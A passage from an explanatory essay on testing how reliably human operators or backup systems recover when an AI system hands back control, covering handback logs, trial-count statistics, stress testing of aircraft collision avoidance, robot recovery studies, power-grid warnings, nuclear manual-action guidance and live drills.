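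Real handbacks are probably harder than these. The first controllers were doing well when the experiment interrupted them, whereas an AI system usually gives up control because something has gone wrong.

### From a log to a coverage figure

A company that operates an AI system could measure coverage on its own handbacks in six steps:

1. Log every handback, and every near-handback in which the system came close to its switching condition. Include the ones that ended well.
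2. Save the full state each time.
3. Restart the fallback from each saved state in a simulator.
4. Score whether it avoided harm and reached a stable condition, and how well.
5. Weight the results by how often each kind of state occurs and how bad a failure would be.
6. Repeat the test after every update to the AI.

The second step is the hardest to get right. For software agents, much of the state is easy to copy. *AgentBaton* (2026) replays an agent's recorded actions in a sealed-off environment to restore its workspace as it was 30% or 75% of the way through a run, and a different model then continues. But the state can include more than the agent's files. In an example from *Do Not Restart* (2026), an agent has to pay an invoice and send the receipt. If it has already paid when another model takes over, restarting the task would pay the invoice twice. A test would miss this error if it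 restored the files but used a payment service with no record of the first payment.

With a human fallback, the state also includes what the person knows and was doing. A simulator session should therefore begin some minutes before the handback, with the AI in control and the person doing whatever people usually do then. A session that begins at the handback, with the person alert and reading the instruments, leaves out part of the problem.

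The choice of states to test matters as much as the copying. *AgentBaton* switches models at fixed points in a run. Ganz and colleagues do the same, to separate the effects of a switch from those of the rule that triggers it. Fixed points make sense for an experiment, but real handbacks presumably cluster where an agent is stuck. Outsiders can't work out the right mix of states for robotaxis because the companies won't say how often their cars ask for help.

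An update to the AI changes the mix of situations it hands back, which can change coverage even if the fallback stays the same. Suppose a self-driving system makes 1,000 handbacks a month. In 900 of them a sensor has failed on a clear road, and the fallback recovers 99%. In the other 100 the car has stopped in a busy junction, and the fallback recovers 60%. The fallback fails 49 times in total, so coverage is 95.1%. An update then lets the AI handle most sensor failures itself, leaving 100 handbacks of each kind. The fallback now fails in 41 of 200 handbacks, and coverage drops to 79.5%.

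The update made the service safer but made coverage look much worse. A company should therefore report how many handbacks occur as well as how many the fallback recovers. The lower coverage figure still matters to anyone who plans to switch the AI off, or who assumed that a fallback with 95% coverage last year would still have it this year.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a fallback fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence. When p is small, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%.

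| Failures in the test | Trials needed to support 1% | Trials needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

Testers have to choose the number of trials in advance, because the bound no longer holds if they keep adding trials until the result looks good enough. It also doesn't hold if they fix the fallback after a failure and then count the trials it passed before the fix.

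The trials also have to be independent draws from the real handbacks. If a company restarts a fixed rule ten times from each of 30 saved states, it gets 300 results. The rule will probably do the same thing from the same state each time, so the company has evidence on only 30 handbacks. If none of them fail, that supports a claim that the fallback fails in at most about 10% of handbacks.

### Looking for rare failures

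Random sampling wastes most of its trials on common, easy states. Importance sampling draws the rare ones more often and then corrects for this. Suppose that 0.1% of handbacks happen in thick fog. A random sample of 3,000 would include about three of them. A tester could instead draw 1,500 states from fog and 1,500 from clear weather. If the fallback fails in 300 of the fog trials (20%) and three of the clear ones (0.2%), the overall failure rate is:

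0.001 × 20% + 0.999 × 0.2% = 0.22%

The tester now knows that a handback in fog is a hundred times as likely to fail, but that fog accounts for only about a tenth of all failures. This result depends on the estimate that 0.1% of handbacks happen in fog. If the true share is ten times as high, the overall failure rate is nearly twice as high.

Importance sampling requires some idea of which situations are dangerous, and adaptive stress testing is a way to find them. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. A learning program controlled the simulated aircraft second by second. It lost points for each unlikely manoeuvre. If the aircraft never came dangerously close, it also lost points in proportion to how far apart they stayed. The run with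 the best score is therefore the most likely path to failure that the program found.

The researchers ran the search on 100 encounters between two aircraft. In 18 it found a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. In one of these, ACAS X instructed a pilot to climb. The simulated pilot took five seconds to respond, during which the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the search found 25 near collisions in 100 encounters. In some, all three pilots received the same instruction, which did not separate them vertically. The developers already knew about this flaw and were working on it.

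The 18% is not a failure rate, because the program kept the worst result from 2,000 simulations of each encounter, and the encounters began with aircraft already likely to conflict. Most of the failures also required manoeuvres that pilots rarely make. Even when a search finds no failures, some may still exist. Stress testing is useful for finding what to fix, but random or weighted sampling is still needed to estimate how often the fallback fails.

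One version of the method compares two systems. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for paths on which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and found 28. They found 39 in the reverse search. After an update, the owner of an AI system could search in the same way for situations from which the fallback recovered under the old version but not under the new one. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changes the scoring so that the search favours severe failures as well as likely ones, which suits a fallback whose failures range from a short delay to a crash.

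### Disturbing a robot in the middle of a task

Some robotics researchers cause a failure on purpose and measure how often the robot recovers. In *Back to the Familiar Future*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) used simulated robot arms that follow written instructions to move household objects. In each test they shifted the gripper, moved the object or knocked it over, usually around when the robot was about to grasp it.

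| Robot controller | Ordinary tasks | After an injected failure |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.3% | 56.3% |
| With recovery method, told when the failure happened | 93.7% | 74.0% |
| With recovery method, detecting the failure itself | 92.0% | 64.4% |

In the recovery method, the robot generates images of the task's later stages before it starts, while everything is still in place. After a failure, it picks one of those images and tries to reach the state shown. More than half of the improvement disappeared when the robot had to detect the failure itself, so a test that tells the fallback when to start can considerably overstate how well the fallback works.

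Shin and colleagues left out failures that the robot could not have reversed, such as damage or an object leaving the work area. This is reasonable for comparing recovery methods, but it makes 74.0% an upper estimate of coverage. If one in five real failures were irreversible, coverage would be about 59%.

Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, used failures the robots got into by themselves, which is closer to what a coverage test needs. When a small detector predicted failure, the arm retraced its recent movements and tried again. On long tasks, this cut the failure rates of three controllers by 19%, 30% and 48%. Giving the controllers twice as long, with no recovery method, raised their success rates by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points, so most of these robots' failures were not due to a shortage of time.

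Their paper also gives a simple way to account for needless interventions. If S and F are the shares of runs that would succeed and fail without the recovery method, c is the fraction of failures it rescues and b is the fraction of successes it spoils, then:

change in success rate = cF − bS

One controller succeeded 124 times for every failure on a set of short tasks. A fallback that rescued every failure but spoiled 1% of the successes would still have increased the number of failures. A test of a fallback should therefore include situations in which it takes over unnecessarily, particularly if the AI it backs up is very reliable.

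### Warning people before a blackout

A 2021 competition tested whether an AI system could give people enough notice to take over (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to run a power network with trust*). Entrants' programs ran a simulated electricity network for a week at a time, while an opponent cut a power line about once a day. A program that expected to lose control could warn a human operator and name the part of the network in trouble.

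The ideal warning came 35 minutes before a blackout, which the organisers judged long enough for an operator to study the problem. A warning in the last ten minutes or more than an hour ahead did not count. A program that avoided a blackout scored 100 points. One that failed after a valid warning scored up to 100, depending on the timing and the location, and one that failed without a valid warning lost 200. To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave the imaginary operator an attention budget. Each warning used one unit, and the budget held at most three units and regained one and a half units a day.

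The best two programs each got through 16 of 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning in five of its eight failures and the runner-up in four, so an operator would have had time to act in about half of the failures. In the winner's other three failures, its alarm came only about ten minutes before the blackout. The published scores also seem to imply that only one of the nine valid warnings named the right area, so the operator would usually have started by looking in the wrong place.

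Another experiment suggests that warnings get harder as the AI improves. The organisers wrote a simple alarm that checked what would overload if a line went down. It gave valid warnings in 21 of 24 scenarios when attached to a program that took no action, but in only 13 when attached to a capable program. The capable program solved the predictable problems itself, so the remaining failures were harder to predict, and false alarms used up the attention budget. Nobody seems to have published a full account of how the winning programs worked. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, found only presentations and code.

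No human operator took part, so the competition measured notice and time but not recovery. The organisers could easily test recovery by pausing the simulation at each warning, handing the network to a working operator and counting how many blackouts that person prevents.

### Time available and time required

When a fire damages a reactor's control cables, operators may have to leave the control room and open or close valves by hand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) sets out how its staff should judge whether a plant can rely on these manual actions. They compare the time available, from the first sign that the action is needed until harm would follow, with the time required. The time required includes working out what has happened, fetching equipment, walking to the valve, turning it and checking that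 it worked.

Under the guidance, an action that succeeds once in three attempts is feasible, but it is reliable only if it succeeds repeatedly, with different crews and under varying conditions. Many claims about human oversight of AI establish only that stepping in is feasible.

A plant must demonstrate each action with at least one randomly selected crew, using normal procedures and the minimum number of staff. By the earlier formula, one success in one trial rules out only a failure rate above 95%. The guidance makes up for this by requiring extra time. It lists what a demonstration leaves out, including smoke, noise, locked doors, stiff handwheels, fire hoses on the floor and differences in people's strength. An expert panel suggested doubling the demonstrated time to allow for these, though the guidance does not require doubling. If 30 minutes were available, a task that took 14 minutes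 in the demonstration would be acceptable under the panel's rule, but one that took 16 would not.

Timing the crews in a small test provides more information than counting how many pass. If ten crews all pass, their true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. But if all ten finish in 12 to 16 minutes when they have 30 minutes available, there is much better reason to trust them, unless a real fire could slow a crew far more than the demonstration did.

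POGO, a US watchdog group, objected to an earlier proposed rule on the same subject, which the NRC later abandoned. POGO wanted every operator to complete the actions within a set time before the NRC gave its approval. Testing everyone would catch a weak crew that testing only one crew could easily miss. The guidance instead relies on training everyone and periodically repeating the more complex demonstrations until all crews have done them.

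Reactor operators in the United States take an operating test every year to keep their licences, generally on a simulator that copies their control room. AI companies could also test their fallbacks on a regular schedule, using a full-scale copy of the real system. But examiners write the scenarios, so passing shows only that operators can handle situations the examiners thought of. Adding saved states from real events would bring the test closer to measuring how many handed-back situations a fallback can recover.

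### Testing people fairly

Three features of a trial make a large difference when the fallback is a person. The first is surprise. Airline pilots had more trouble recovering from a stall they weren't expecting, even minutes after practising the recovery, so an announced test measures people when they are better prepared than they will be on duty. Staff can agree in advance to a test sometime in the next few months without learning the day. In airport security, software already inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, and screeners find out only afterwards that it was a test.

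Test drivers, instructors and volunteers are likely to do better than average, so a fair sample comes from the roster and includes new employees and the night shift. Testers need to score the quality of the response as well as its speed, because many drivers in takeover experiments reacted within a few seconds but then braked or swerved far too hard.

Few tests of people working with AI do all this, but some at least vary how well the AI performs. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a method called Joint Activity Testing. The researchers had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses review ten past intensive care cases and rate how worried they were about each patient. The participants worked without AI, with its prediction that the patient would need emergency care, with its notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

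Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The drop could presumably exceed 100% because people could end up more worried about the stable patients than about the emergencies. Showing the notes alongside the predictions made no significant difference, although a designer might have expected them to help people catch the AI's errors.

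The AI did badly on some cases that nurses handled easily by themselves. When the nurses saw the AI's misleading prediction, it changed how they read the chart, so they could no longer judge those cases as well as they would have without it. Testing the nurses and the AI separately would have missed this effect and made the nurses look like a good fallback for those cases.

An overall average would also have hidden it. If the AI were highly accurate on 95% of patients and badly misleading on 5%, the midpoints of those ranges would give an average improvement of about 52%. Morey and colleagues therefore report results separately for cases in which the AI does well, moderately and badly. They also found that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would recover from its mistakes, so an organisation still needs to run the test even if it assigns its most senior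 staff.

The experiment tested people working with a faulty AI, so it does not show how they would do if the AI had switched itself off. That might be easier, since nothing would be misleading them. Also, most of the participants were students. The method's developers acknowledge that it is expensive and slow compared with automated tests of the AI alone, and they are building software to make it quicker.

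### Drills on the live system

Another approach is to switch off part of the real system and see what happens. Software companies do this regularly. Netflix, for example, wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Such a drill uses the real backup, staff and workload, so its results don't depend on the accuracy of a simulator. It also exposes faults that build up while a fallback is idle, such as an expired password or a phone number that no longer works.

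The same idea could apply to plants that use AI to set temperatures and flows. In a field test by the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR, an AI system controlled part of a chemical plant for 35 days. Under a 2026 proposal, chemical plants would have to prove that they can run for 72 hours without AI. Each plant would define in advance what triggers the switch to manual control, authorize its control room operators to make the switch, and set a target such as reaching stable control within 30 minutes. When the AI was turned back on, it would at first only give advice.

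The proposal illustrates this with a hypothetical exercise on a distillation column, in which operators expect to stabilise the unit in 15 to 30 minutes but take much longer. It includes no data from a real plant, so it doesn't show whether plants would pass or whether 72 hours is the right length.

A three-day drill of this kind would test endurance well, because it would involve several shifts and show whether the plant has enough people who know the manual settings. But it contains only one handback, and managers would naturally choose a quiet week when the plant is running normally. The crew would then take over in one of the easiest states it will face. A plant could test harder handbacks by starting simulator sessions from its worst saved states, and keep the live drill for what a simulator leaves out.

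The main argument against live drills is their risk, which rules them out for some systems. An airline should not disconnect an autopilot in a steep bank mid-flight to test the crew. Elsewhere, organisers can limit the danger by starting with a small part of the system, agreeing when to stop, and keeping the AI running in the background so that it can take back control. A hospital might switch off an alert system on one ward for an hour with extra nurses present. The extra nurses make the drill safer, but they also make the result less informative because they won't be there when the system really fails.

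### Realism, cost and states nobody has seen

Simulators tend to be least accurate in the extreme states that matter most in a coverage test. On Air France 447, the aircraft left the range for which investigators had a valid model. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out the alarms that would accompany a real sensor fault. This is a serious objection to any coverage figure that comes only from simulation, but a company can check how far to trust its simulator by replaying logged handbacks whose outcomes it knows. If people recovered from 450 of 500 real handbacks and from 490 of the same 500 in the simulator, the simulator is too easy.

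More detailed simulators cost more to run. Stress testing can work in them, as in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021), but each search takes many simulations. Testers can save money by searching for failures in a crude simulator first, then rerunning only those failures in the detailed one.

Testing a human fallback mostly takes people's time. A software fallback can run 3,000 trials overnight, but 3,000 half-hour sessions with people would take 1,500 hours in a simulator. An airline might manage that over a few years, but a small hospital could not. Organisations that use the same AI system could share the work if their staff and conditions are similar. Otherwise they would have to accept a weaker claim, such as a failure rate below about 5%, which 60 sessions without a failure would support. Most organisations know far less than that about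 their fallbacks.

The hardest objection is that a log contains only states that have already occurred. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much is missing, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the number of kinds of handback that appear exactly once in the log, divided by the total number of handbacks. If 30 of 1,000 logged handbacks are the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next one will be of a new kind is about 3%. Even a fallback that recovers from everything in the log might then have a coverage of only 97%.

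The estimate depends on how finely the testers divide handbacks into kinds and on the future resembling the period the log covers. A robotaxi company could have logged a million handbacks before December 2025 without any involving a citywide power cut. Stress testing can reach some situations missing from the log, because the search doesn't depend on what has already happened, but it can only combine disturbances that someone has built into the simulator.
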